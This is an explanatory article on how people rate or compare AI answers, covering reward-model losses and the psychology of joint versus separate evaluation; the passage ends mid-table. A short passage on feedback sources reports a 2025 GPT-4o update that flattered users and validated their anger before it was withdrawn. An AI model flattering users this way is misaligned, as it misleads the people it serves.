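# Which Qualities of AI Answers People Can Judge Only Side by Side

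## How people rate and compare AI answers

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. Developers improve these programs partly by collecting judgments of their answers. A feedback protocol sets out what the judge sees, what question the judge answers and what form the reply takes. Depending on the protocol, the judge may score one answer at a time or choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. These two methods can produce different verdicts on the same answers. Psychologists explain this with the evaluability hypothesis, which holds that some qualities are hard to judge without something to compare them with.

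The judge may be an annotator (a person whom a developer pays or asks to judge answers) or a model judge (a language model that does the same job).

### From judgments to a trained model

The best-known way to use such judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) divides into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, the developer trains a language model to respond to users' questions. Second, the developer collects human preferences and trains a reward model on them to predict the score or preference an annotator would give. Third, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

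The reward model scores answers in place of people because the last training step produces far more answers than people could read. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and an answer. It learns to score quality only from the recorded judgments. If a factual error barely affected the annotators' judgments, the reward model is unlikely to lower its score much for that kind of error, and training will probably do little to make the language model avoid it.

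A simpler method leaves the language model unchanged and filters its output. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) used this method to study feedback protocols. Alpaca-7B, a small early model, wrote five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. The researchers trained reward models on about 71,000 judgments from GPT-3.5-Turbo. They also bought 6,000 judgments from human annotators to study how people use each protocol, but these were too few for training. For each new prompt, Alpaca then wrote 64 answers, and the system kept the one with the highest reward score.

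### One prompt under three protocols

One prompt in that study is a question about Manchester United's all-time leading goal scorer. The correct answer gives Wayne Rooney, with 253 goals, and the other gives a Sir Ralph Chapman, with 414.

In isolated rating, the annotator sees the prompt and one answer, and picks a whole number from 1 to 7. The guidelines mention accuracy, coherence and harmlessness but also allow personal judgment. A 1 means the answer is useless or even damaging, and a 7 means the annotator can't think of a way to improve it. Three annotators each gave the Rooney answer a 7, while the Chapman answer got three 1s.

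In a side-by-side comparison, the annotator sees the prompt with both answers and chooses A, B or "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)". In one comparison, all three annotators chose Rooney, and one cited Google.

In *side-by-side rating*, the annotator sees both answers at once, as in a comparison, but gives each its own score from 1 to 7. This pair might again get a 7 and a 1. Bansal and colleagues collected these ratings as a third protocol.

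The football question is an easy case. One annotator who saw only the Chapman answer wrote that it should have been Rooney, so that person didn't need a second answer to judge the first.

### Two training objectives

Scores and choices require different loss functions. A loss function measures how far the reward model's output is from the recorded judgment, and training minimizes the average loss.

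For isolated ratings, Bansal and colleagues rescaled each rating to lie between 0 and 1 and used the squared error:

loss = (σ(f(x, y)) − a′)²

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, f(x, y) is the number the reward model outputs, and a′ is the rescaled rating. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the rescaling turns a 7 into 1 and a 4 into 0.5. If the reward model outputs 2, the predicted rescaled rating is σ(2), or about 0.88. The loss is then about 0.014 if the annotator gave a 7 and about 0.145 if the annotator gave a 4.

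Comparisons contain no number to aim at, so developers turn to the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised for experiments with paired comparisons. It assigns each item a hidden strength p, greater than zero, and sets the probability that a judge prefers item 1 to item 2 at p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). Writing each strength as e^r, where r can be any number, turns that fraction into σ(r₁ − r₂). Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of:

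loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

In this formula, y⁺ is the answer the annotator chose, y⁻ is the one they rejected, r(x, y) is the reward model's score, and log is the natural logarithm. The loss is 0.69 when the two answers score the same. It falls to 0.13 when the chosen answer scores 2 points higher and rises to 2.13 when the rejected answer scores 2 points higher.

### What scores and choices leave out

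The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so comparisons don't set an absolute level for the scores. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score changes no predicted preference. The constant can even differ between prompts. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that a term that depends only on the prompt doesn't change Bradley–Terry preferences. A pair of bad answers therefore produces a winner just as a pair of good ones does, and nothing in the data shows that the winner of the bad pair is bad. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends testing reward models trained this way on pairs not used in training, and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of value.

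A bare choice also doesn't show how much better the winner is. Another prompt in the Alpaca study asked for a sentence about a restaurant that serves English food at high prices. The first answer called the restaurant "English-style", and the second called it "English-speaking". Rated in isolation, these answers averaged about 6 and 4, while the football answers averaged about 7 and 1, yet in both cases the comparison data record only that the first answer won. Some protocols also ask how strong the preference is, but Lambert reports that developers commonly reduce the reply to a winner and a loser before training. This can discard useful information. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) multiplied the loss for each pair by the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3, and their reward model's score on the benchmark RewardBench rose from 91.5 to 92.7 out of 100.

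Researchers often drop ties from preference data. In the data of Bansal and colleagues, the majority of annotators rated 30.9% of pairs equal, and the training procedure drops all equal pairs because its loss function requires a winner. Wang and colleagues gave their annotators no tie option, hoping they would look harder at small differences, and then excluded the 22% of pairs on which the annotators' preferences averaged out to roughly zero. Ties can be kept, however. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) examines rating systems that count a draw as half a win for each side, which pulls the two models' ratings together. Dropping ties removes examples from which the reward model could have learned which differences do not matter.

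Rating answers one at a time records how good each answer is but misses small differences between them. In the Alpaca study, about 80% of ratings were above 4, and annotators gave a large share of answers the top score of 7, so a better answer among those could not score higher. When the researchers converted the ratings into preferences, 40.8% of pairs were tied. Ratings also depend on how each person uses the scale, since one annotator may give a 5 where another gives a 6.

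Studies have not settled which loss trains the better reward model. Wang and colleagues trained 70-billion-parameter models on scores and on choices for the same answers, and the best results were close, at 93.0 for regression on helpfulness scores and 92.7 for Bradley–Terry training from scratch. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) used the same two datasets with a wide pool of base models and found that regression did much better. However, indistinguishable pairs had already been removed from the preference dataset, so the comparison was not quite even.

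A developer can also collect ratings of single answers and turn them into pairs for training. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, pairs answers that GPT-4 scored highly with answers it scored lower. Lee and colleagues showed that subtracting one rating from another removes whatever shifted all the ratings for that prompt, such as a general dislike of the topic, but can also make the estimates noisier. For linear reward models, neither training on ratings nor training on pairs is always better. If nobody noticed an error while rating an answer alone, no choice of loss function can correct for it.

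### Answers in view and kind of reply

Moving from rating answers in isolation to comparing them side by side changes both the evaluation mode (how many answers the judge sees at once) and the response scale (whether the judge scores each answer or chooses between them).

| | A score for each answer | A choice between answers |
|---|---|---|
| **One answer in view** | Isolated rating | Impossible, since a choice needs two answers |
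| **Two answers in view** | Side-by-side rating | Side-by-side comparison |

If an answer with a subtle error does well in isolated ratings but loses in comparisons, annotators may have noticed the error only after seeing the second answer. In that case, the developer has to show them a second answer. Or annotators may have noticed the error from the start but thought it worth less than a point on a seven-point scale, so it affected the result only when they had to pick a winner. A finer scale might then be enough.

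Side-by-side rating, in which people see two answers together and rate each on a scale, can help show whether isolated ratings and side-by-side comparisons disagree because people see both answers or because they choose between them instead of rating them. It uses the same scale as isolated rating but shows both answers, as side-by-side comparison does. The groups of people using each method should also be comparable. Bansal and colleagues used 13 annotators for isolated ratings and another 13 for comparisons, so some of the disagreement they measured between the methods may come from differences in taste.

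Annotators may have produced a dataset's "ratings" by judging answers side by side or one at a time. In Wang and colleagues' study, annotators received a prompt with two answers, scored each on a five-point scale from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and several other qualities, and then stated a preference. Their scores are side-by-side ratings, even though developers use them to train regression models as they would isolated ratings. Because annotators could see both answers throughout, the data also isolate the effect of the response scale. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases.

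### Where each protocol is in use

Companies that pay for annotation mostly buy comparisons. In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert writes that training on relative judgments is common practice and that ratings are often collected as additional information.

Developers collect many isolated ratings through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chat products, which form a two-point scale. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added this data as a reward signal. The updated model, released on 25 April 2025, flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company blamed a combination of changes and thought that user feedback had probably made the problem worse. Side-by-side comparisons did not prevent the release. OpenAI's trials with small groups of users track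 these preferences as well as thumbs ratings, and the results had looked favourable.

Visitors to the public website Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, compare AI answers side by side. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and then picks one, calls a tie or rejects both. The site reveals the models' names after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a statistical model called Bradley–Terry is used to turn the votes into a ranking. Under the site's leaderboard policy, a model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard. Arena passes some of the feedback on to model developers, so the votes can also influence training. In July 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the site also began ranking models with reward models built from millions of its users' preferences.

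Arena has moved away from pairwise comparisons for long tasks. In its Agent Mode, a user works with one agent in a single thread, sometimes for hundreds of turns. The agent leaderboard draws on signals from individual sessions, such as task success and users' comments on the work, instead of pairwise votes. Few people would want to do the same long task twice to compare the results.

Model judges can also score single answers or compare pairs, with some extra steps that human annotators do not need. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had model judges either score one answer from 1 to 7 or choose between two, with ties allowed. They calculated each score as an average of the seven numbers, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each, so a score could fall between whole numbers. They ran each comparison twice, with the answers in both orders, because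 model judges tend to favour one position. Bansal and colleagues also ran both orders with GPT-3.5-Turbo and recorded a tie whenever the preferred answer changed with the order, which happened in 47.1% of comparisons. These ties differ from those of the study's human annotators, who could judge two answers equally good or bad, an option the model's prompt did not include.

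## Why an attribute can decide a comparison and vanish in a rating

Most of the evidence for the evaluability hypothesis comes from imaginary purchases and hiring decisions. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Christopher Hsee (1996) asked 116 students to imagine they were music majors looking for a used music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered about $27 for the larger dictionary and $19 for the smaller one. Students who saw only one offered about $20 for the larger dictionary or $24 for the smaller one.

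Psychologists call the first arrangement joint evaluation and the second separate evaluation. If people value one option more in joint evaluation and the other more in separate evaluation, the result is a joint-separate reversal. Every student in this study stated the most they would pay, so the reversal can't come from a switch between scoring and choosing. In the terms of feedback protocols, Hsee compared isolated rating with side-by-side rating.

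According to Hsee, the number of entries is hard to evaluate alone. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, or whether 20,000 is, so the number was little help in deciding what to pay. But anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect. Students who saw both dictionaries could see that one had twice as many entries, and this outweighed its torn cover. Evaluability is how well a judge can tell, without a comparison, whether a given value is good or bad. According to the evaluability hypothesis, hard-to-evaluate attributes have less weight in separate evaluation than in joint evaluation, and easy-to-evaluate attributes have more.

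Hsee's next study used two numerical attributes, because the dictionary result might have been caused by pairing a yes-or-no attribute, whether the cover was torn, with a numerical one, the number of entries. Hsee asked 112 students at the University of Illinois at Chicago what salary they would pay a programmer to work in a language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs in two years and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Students who saw both offered $33,200 to the experienced candidate and $31,200 to the one with better grades. Students who saw only one candidate offered $26,800 if it was the experienced one and $32,700 if it was the one with better grades.

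These students knew their own university's grading scale, but they confirmed in a short questionnaire that they had little idea how many KY programs counted as a lot. They valued the candidate with good grades about equally under both arrangements. They valued the experienced candidate at $6,400 less when they couldn't see that the rival had written only ten programs.

Bazerman, Loewenstein and White (1992) found an earlier reversal when they asked people to imagine a dispute with a neighbour over sharing the proceeds from a vacant lot. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) report the results for two settlements in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*. One paid the participant $600 and the neighbour $800, and the other paid each of them $500. Side by side, 75% of participants found the first settlement more acceptable. When they rated settlements one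 at a time, 71% gave the equal split the higher rating. People can see at once that a split is unequal, but it is hard for them to judge whether $600 is a good settlement without seeing another offer.

This study is weaker evidence than the dictionaries, because participants chose in one condition and rated in the other. Bazerman, Tenbrunsel and Wade-Benzoni also proposed a rival explanation in 1998, that people want to be treated fairly but think they should take the larger sum, and that comparing options gives more weight to what they think they should do. Hsee and colleagues accept that this may explain choices between money and fairness, but doubt that it works in general, since nobody can say in advance whether an employer "should" prefer grades or programming experience.

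### From a value to a judgment

Hsee and colleagues describe evaluability with a graph they call an evaluation function, which shows how good a judge thinks an option is at each value of an attribute. In their example, two applicants have scores of 610 and 590 on the GMAT, an admissions test for business schools. Anyone who sees both scores can tell that 610 is better. When different people judge each applicant, their ratings depend on what they know about the test.

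Suppose first that they know only that higher is better. They can't tell whether a score of 610 is good, so on average they treat it as neutral, and they do the same with 590. If v(x) is the judgment of score x and 0 is neutral, then v(x) = 0 for every score and the graph of v is a flat line.

Now suppose they know the average, R, and treat it as the neutral point. Scores above R look good and scores below it look bad, so the graph is a step:

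v(x) = 1 if x > R, and v(x) = −1 if x < R

If the average is 500, both applicants look good and the judges don't distinguish between them. If it is 600, one looks good and the other bad.

Finally, suppose they know the worst score, W, and the best, B. Every increase in the score now improves the judgment, and in the simplest case the graph is a straight line:

v(x) = 2(x − W) / (B − W) − 1

The slope depends on the range of scores. If scores run from 400 to 800, the 20 points between the applicants change v by 0.1. If they run from 550 to 650, the same 20 points change it by 0.4. Real graphs are less tidy because people guess at what they haven't been told. Someone who knows only the average will still assume that 700 is much better than 601, so the graph is an S-shaped curve instead of a step.

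Hsee and colleagues tested this account on 294 students, who each rated one applicant to a university. The applicant, Jane, had taken an "Academic Potential Exam" in her own country. The questionnaire's 12 versions combined four possible scores with three levels of knowledge about the exam. The table gives the students' average ratings of Jane's potential, from 0 (extremely poor) to 10 (extremely good).

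| What the students knew | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average is 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The worst is 1,100 and the best 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

In the top row, the ratings don't differ significantly between any two scores. In the middle row, they differ significantly only between scores on opposite sides of the average. In the bottom row, they differ significantly between every pair of scores. The same 300 points moved the rating by 0.7 in the top row and by 5.3 in the bottom row, though no student in either row saw a second applicant. The top-row ratings rise slightly with the score, and with only about 25 students per version, they can't show that the true slope is zero. They do show that an attribute can lose most of its weight even when the judge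 reads its exact value and knows that it matters.

Surveys about public spending have also produced answers that change little with quantity. Hsee and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Desvousges and others, which asked what people would pay each year to stop migrating birds from dying in uncovered oil ponds. One group read that the measure would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88.

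A reversal needs two attributes. Call the option that is better on the hard attribute J and the one that is better on the easy attribute S. If the overall judgment is simply the sum of the judgments on each attribute, the gap between the options is:

V(J) − V(S) = [v(x_J) − v(x_S)] + [u(y_J) − u(y_S)]

Here x is the hard attribute, such as the number of entries, and y is the easy one, such as the state of the cover. The functions v and u turn x and y into judgments. In separate evaluation v is nearly flat, so the first bracket is close to zero, and S wins because the second bracket is negative. In joint evaluation everyone can see that J is better on x, so the first bracket becomes positive, and J wins if it outweighs the second.

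If it isn't larger, S still wins both times, but by a smaller margin in joint evaluation. A comparison can therefore make an attribute matter much more without causing a reversal, and a researcher who counts only reversals will miss these cases.

### Turning the reversal on and off

The dictionaries and the programmers differed in many ways apart from evaluability, so they can't show that evaluability caused the reversals. In two further experiments Hsee kept the products the same and changed only what people knew about them.

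The first study used two televisions and 98 students at the University of Chicago. One set had a "clarity" rating of 90 and a "warranty" rating of 9, and the other had ratings of 40 and 18. At first the students were told only that higher was better, which made both attributes hard to evaluate, and they offered more for the first television whether they saw one set or two. Then Hsee told them that the warranty rating was the length of the warranty in months. Students who saw both sets still offered more for the clearer picture, but those who saw only one now offered more for the longer warranty. The difference among students who saw only one set could have arisen by chance (p = 0.12), although the overall change between the two arrangements was significant.

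The second experiment removed a reversal by making the hard attribute easier. It used 202 students and two CD changers, which are players that hold several discs. One held 5 discs and had total harmonic distortion of 0.003%, and the other held 20 discs and had distortion of 0.01%. All the students learned that lower distortion means better sound. Half of them also read that most CD changers range from 0.002% (best) to 0.012% (worst). The average prices they offered were:

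| What the students knew and saw | 5 discs, 0.003% distortion | 20 discs, 0.01% distortion |
|---|---|---|
| No range, both players | $228 | $204 |
| No range, one player | $212 | $256 |
| Range, both players | $222 | $186 |
| Range, one player | $222 | $177 |

Students who were given the range preferred the player with better sound under both arrangements, while the preference reversed between arrangements among students who weren't given it. Hsee randomly assigned students to versions that differed only in whether they included the range, so this is the best evidence that evaluability itself matters.

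Mentioning the range had a much larger effect on students who saw one player than on students who saw both, which suggests that it did more than draw attention to sound quality. Among students who saw both, the lead of the better-sounding 5-disc player grew from $24 to $36. Among students who saw one, a $44 lead for the 20-disc player became a $45 lead for the 5-disc player. Most of that change came from the 20-disc player, whose price fell by $79, while the price of the 5-disc player rose by only $10. Once students knew the range, they could recognise that the 20-disc player's 0.01% was poor.

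Older explanations of preference reversals concern the response scale. According to the prominence principle, for example, people give the most important attribute more weight when they choose between two options than when they adjust one option until it is as good as the other. Hsee argued that this principle can't explain the results for the televisions or the CD changers, because the extra information changed how easily students could judge an attribute but not how important it was.

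The response scale alone can still reverse preferences. Hsee and colleagues describe a 1997 study by Nowlis and Simonson in which all participants saw several products together. Participants who had to choose a single product favoured cheap ones, such as a $139 Goldstar microwave oven, while those who rated how likely they were to buy each product favoured better brands, such as a $179 Panasonic. Telling participants the range of microwave prices didn't remove the difference.

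### When a worse option gets the higher rating

In the studies so far, each option was better in one respect. *Less Is Better* (Hsee, 1998) found that people who judge options separately can offer more for one even when the other contains everything in it and more. Hsee asked 104 students what they would pay for dinnerware in a clearance sale. The smaller set had 24 pieces: eight dinner plates, eight bowls and eight dessert plates, all in good condition. The larger set had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken. Students who saw both sets offered more for the larger one ($32.03 versus $29.70), but students who saw only one set offered more for the smaller one ($32.69 versus $23.25).

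The students who saw only one set seem to have judged it by the average condition of its pieces instead of the total. If an intact piece counts as 1 and a broken piece as 0, the larger set has a total of 31 and an average of 0.78, while the smaller has a total of 24 and an average of 1. Hsee's explanation involves the same ratio. He argued that people find it hard to tell whether 31 intact pieces is a good number, so they compare it with the 40 pieces in the set and conclude that the set is incomplete.

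Two AI answers can differ in the same way. If one makes six correct points and the other makes the same six, four more correct points and one mistake, the second contains more correct information, but the average quality of its points is lower. An annotator who judges by the average will rate it lower. That may be the right decision, because a false statement can mislead the reader, while a broken saucer does no comparable harm.

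People judging a single option often compare it with something else. In another of the 1998 experiments, 69 students saw drawings of ice cream servings from two vendors. One vendor put 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup, and the other heaped 7 ounces into a 5-ounce cup. Students who saw only one serving offered $1.66 for the larger and $2.26 for the smaller, because they judged the amount by how full the cup was. Students who saw both offered $1.85 for the larger and $1.56 for the smaller. Hsee expected people in the ice cream business to be less easily misled, since they know what 7 ounces is worth.

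People can also judge a thing by comparing it with others of the same kind. Hsee had 83 students rate the generosity of a friend who had given them a present, on a scale from 0 to 6. The friend's average rating was 5.63 for a $45 scarf from a shop whose scarves cost $5 to $50, but 5.00 for a $55 coat from a shop whose coats cost $50 to $500. Annotators may likewise score an answer against what they expect for that kind of prompt, so a good reply to an easy question could get a higher rating than a more valuable reply to a hard one.

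### Replications

Hsee's samples were small, and later researchers have repeated several of the experiments with more people. The effects on isolated judgments have replicated better than the preferences people show when they see both options.

Wong and Feldman (2025), in *Choice Bracketing revisited*, repeated the programmer study with 896 Americans recruited online, who picked salaries in steps of $10,000. When participants saw only one candidate, the one with better grades again received higher offers, but the effect was smaller, with a Cohen's d of 0.46 compared with 1.28 in the original. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Participants who saw both candidates offered them almost the same salary (d = 0.05), so there was no full reversal. The preference for the experienced candidate in the original study was not statistically significant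 either.

The averages still moved as the hypothesis predicts. On Wong and Feldman's salary scale, the experienced candidate rose from 3.89 when rated alone to 4.80 in the comparison, while the candidate with better grades stayed at about 4.9. Seeing both candidates gave programming experience more weight, but not enough to outweigh grades. Wong and Feldman suggest that employers' preferences may have changed since the 1990s. They also note that a five-point grade scale may have confused Americans used to a four-point one.

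The less-is-better experiments have a similar record. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) repeated three of them with 403 participants in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*. The effect sizes below come from *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a talk about the replication given at a meeting of SIPS, a society for improving psychological research.

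| Experiment | What participants saw | Option they favoured | Original effect | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarf and coat | One gift | Cheaper gift | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Ice cream | One serving | Smaller serving | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Dinnerware | One set | Smaller set | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Ice cream | Both servings | Larger serving | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Dinnerware | Both sets | Larger set | 0.37 | 0.09 |

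The replication figures in the last two rows use a version of the measure for people who judge both options, so they may not be exactly comparable with the originals. Even so, the preference for the larger dinnerware set nearly disappeared. The speaker concluded that the proposed mechanism may not cause the effect.

That objection has some force for the dinnerware. The larger set includes everything in the smaller one, so people who can see both should clearly prefer it. But perhaps some of them didn't want broken saucers at any price. If so, they valued a complete set for its own sake, not just because completeness was the easiest thing to judge. The CD changer experiment is less open to this objection because it changed evaluability directly, and repeating it with a larger sample would better test the mechanism.

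The scarf and coat experiment has had the largest test. *Many Labs 2* repeated 28 published findings with 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories, giving each experiment to about half of its samples. It found the effect again among both American and international participants, according to *Ok Google*, a paper on collecting data through voice assistants. However, nobody in the experiment sees both gifts, so it doesn't test what a comparison would change.

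Full reversals still appear in new experiments. *The Closing-the-Gap Effect* reports a preregistered study in which 273 people said how likely they were to buy candy from students trying to reach a sales goal. People who saw two students said they were more likely to buy from the one farther from the goal (5.90 against 4.73). People who saw only one student said they were more likely to buy if it was the student closer to the goal (5.78 against 5.33).

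### The general theory and its assumptions

*General Evaluability Theory* (Hsee and Zhang, 2010) extended the hypothesis from reversals to the broader question of when people react to differences in something they care about. Their reaction depends on whether they judge the options together or separately, what they already know, and the nature of the attribute. People are born with a sense of whether a room is too cold, so they can judge one without training or a second room for comparison. They have no such sense for the size of a diamond, so they must either learn what sizes are usual or see two diamonds together.

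Knowledge can therefore partly replace a comparison, as it did for the students who knew the range of Jane's exam. Annotators rarely rate just one answer. Hsee and colleagues treat joint and separate evaluation as the ends of a continuum, because someone who judges options one after another can remember the earlier ones. An annotator who has rated two hundred answers knows what a typical answer looks like, whereas the students who rated a dictionary on its own had seen only that one. The experiments may therefore overstate how much experienced annotators would gain from seeing a second answer.

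Greater sensitivity isn't always an advantage. Hsee and colleagues give the example of an ugly loudspeaker that sounds slightly better than an attractive one at the same price. In the shop, a buyer can hear the difference and may choose the ugly one. At home, the buyer has nothing to compare it with and no longer notices the better sound, but sees the ugly case every day. Hsee and colleagues conclude that joint evaluation is probably better for finding the objectively most valuable option, while separate evaluation may be better for predicting how people will feel about an option they use alone. Later researchers call the tendency to overrate such differences "distinction bias".

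Hsee and colleagues also assume that judges care about the attribute, that more of it is always better or always worse, and that judges know which. Sound quality meets these assumptions, but the length of an AI answer doesn't, because a longer answer may be more thorough or just padded. When annotators disagree about whether longer is better, a comparison makes the difference in length obvious but doesn't show which answer is better.

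Judges must also be able to see the value. Hsee's students could read the number of entries in the dictionary's description, and their only difficulty was deciding whether it was a good number. Annotators aren't told how many false statements an answer contains. If they miss an error, they can't evaluate it, and knowing the typical error rate of AI answers wouldn't help them find it. A second answer might help if it contradicts the first, but detecting an error this way is different from judging how bad a known value is.

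Most of the hard-to-evaluate attributes in this research were numbers, but the qualities of a written answer seldom are. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* reviews earlier studies and notes that the attribute people can judge in isolation is often qualitative, while the one that needs a comparison is almost always quantitative.

The closest parallel to AI answers in this literature is the Dr. Fox studies, a set of experiments on lectures. Students rated lively lecturers who said little of substance higher than duller ones who covered the material in depth. In 1984 the psychologist Herbert Marsh, whom Hsee and colleagues quote, suggested that students can judge a lecturer's expressiveness in isolation because they have heard many speakers, but have no standard for how much a lecture should cover. Marsh predicted that if students compared a lecture rich in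 content with a thin one, their ratings would depend more on content.

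## Sorting qualities by how well they can be judged alone

Before collecting any judgments, a developer can use the evaluability hypothesis to predict which qualities will have too little weight in isolated ratings. The procedure is to list the qualities that matter and ask three questions about each:

1. Can the annotator see how the answer does on this quality?
2. Does the annotator know which direction is better?
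3. Does the annotator know what a typical, a best and a worst value look like?

These groups are predictions from theory and still need testing on AI answers. They apply to human annotators. A model judge may have far more information about what answers usually look like, so a developer would have to sort the qualities again for it.

The third question comes from the evaluability hypothesis, and it matters when people judge error rates. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on questions that doctors had sent to specialists. The worst system's advice could have caused severe harm in 24.6% of cases. That figure is easier to judge next to the 2.9% for the best system and the 37% for doing nothing.

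Hsee and colleagues assumed the answer to the other two questions was yes. When the answer is no, telling annotators what is typical won't restore the quality's weight in their judgment.

### Three groups of qualities

Annotators should be able to judge a quality alone when the answer to all three questions is yes. Grammar is one example, since fluent readers notice bad grammar and know what good grammar looks like. Yes-or-no qualities are usually easy too, because people know both possible values. Hsee and colleagues give the example of whether an accountant has a professional licence. Whether a model refused to answer is similar, but whether the refusal was justified is a separate quality and may be much harder to judge. Following a stated format also belongs in this group because the prompt supplies the standard, but only if annotators can check it at a glance. They will notice a missing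 bullet list more easily than an answer that runs to 230 words instead of 200.

Other qualities need a comparison. A reader can see how detailed a travel plan is but may not realise that it could have included opening times and prices until they read a second plan that does. Similarly, an annotator may not notice that a 400-word answer is padded until they see another that gives the same information in 150 words. Comparing lengths reveals padding only if the two answers have similar content.

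Omissions also belong in this group, although annotators can't see them in the answer. In *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment*, Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues (2003) gave 83 students a description of a car that covered its price and three good features. Students who saw only this car rated it 1.29 on average, on a scale from −4 to 4. Students who also read about a second car, with six other good features, rated the first one 0.66. Only the students who saw one car tended to name the features they had just read about as the most important in any car. The second description may have made students think of features that the first left out. It also made the second car sound better, so part of the drop may be ordinary contrast.

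A second answer can reveal an omission only if it contains the missing point. When both answers leave it out, neither looks incomplete.

Evidence from physicians fits the prediction but doesn't prove it. In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023) had physicians judge answers from Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2 and from other physicians. When the raters judged answers to 140 questions one at a time, they found nothing important missing from 88.1% of the model's answers and 87.1% of the physicians' answers. When they compared answers to 1,066 questions side by side, they judged that the physician's answer omitted more in 64.0% of pairs and the model's answer in 6.3%.

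The physicians also answered a different question in each task. One answer can omit more than another and still contain everything important, so their judgments may have been consistent. The model's answers were also more than twice as long, with a median of 794 characters against 338, and the raters may have taken length as a sign of completeness.

Large omissions show up even when answers are rated alone. In *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), clinicians found important information missing from 47.2% of answers by a general model called Flan-PaLM, 15.1% of those by the first Med-PaLM and 11.1% of those by other clinicians. These results suggest that experts rating answers one at a time will notice serious gaps but miss smaller differences between fairly good answers.

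Annotators can't judge the last group of qualities even side by side, unless they have outside evidence. If two answers give different boiling points for an obscure compound, an annotator who doesn't know the compound can see that they disagree but not which is right. It is even harder to judge whether a model's stated confidence matches its grounds. If one answer makes a claim with 90% confidence and another makes the same claim with 60%, knowing that the claim is true doesn't settle which level of confidence was appropriate. The annotator would need a record of how often the model's claims at each level turn out to be true, which a pair of answers doesn't contain.

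### Why correctness can fall into any group

Hsee and colleagues stress that evaluability depends on the judge and the context as well as the attribute. Correctness is an example. Most adults who read that 17 times 6 is 112 can find the mistake without help, as one annotator did with the wrong name for Manchester United's top scorer.

If an answer gives a museum's closing day as Monday, an annotator who sees only that answer will probably accept it because it sounds plausible. Seeing a second answer that gives Tuesday shows the annotator that at least one is wrong, which is a reason to look it up. An annotator without the time or permission to search can only guess.

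If both answers say the museum closes on Mondays when it actually closes on Tuesdays, comparing them may make the error look more credible. The same kind of factual error can therefore belong to any of the three groups, depending on what the annotator knows, what the other answer contains and whether the protocol allows outside research.

Expertise can also change what people look for. In another experiment by Sanbonmatsu and colleagues, 171 students read about four features of a bicycle and then listed the features that matter most in a bicycle. Students who knew little about bicycles listed an average of 2.31 features from the description they had read and 1.00 from a similar description they hadn't seen. The most knowledgeable students listed 2.22 and 1.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This group had only 18 students, so the result is tentative, but it suggests that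 experts bring their own list of what should be there. An annotator needs such a list to notice an omission without a second answer.

A developer should therefore sort qualities separately for each kind of task and each pool of annotators. "Correctness" is too broad a label for one prediction, so the developer needs a narrower one, such as "correctness of drug doses, judged by people without medical training."

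### Asking annotators what they can judge

The developer's own answers to the three questions may be wrong, so it makes sense to ask some annotators. Hsee asked the students in his study of two programmers similar questions. After they had named a salary, he asked whether they had "any idea how good" the candidate's grade average was, and how experienced someone with that number of KY programs would be. On a scale from 1 ("I don't have any idea") to 4 ("I have a clear idea"), their answers averaged 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for programs.

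The same wording works for AI answers with small changes:

- "Do you have any idea how good the grammar of this answer is?"
- "This answer lists three side effects. Do you have any idea whether that is many or few for this drug?"
- "Do you have any idea how often claims made with this much confidence turn out to be true?"

These scores are best for ranking qualities, since no particular score marks the point where a quality becomes easy to judge. In the CD changer study, telling students the range of distortion values raised the score for distortion only from 1.98 to 2.53, while the score for the number of discs stayed at about 3.2. But telling them the range still removed the preference reversal.

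Hsee's questions are less reliable when a quality's value isn't printed on the page. An annotator who has missed a false claim may still report a very clear idea of how accurate the answer is. The questionnaire therefore also needs items for the other two questions.

| What the item tests | Sample item | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
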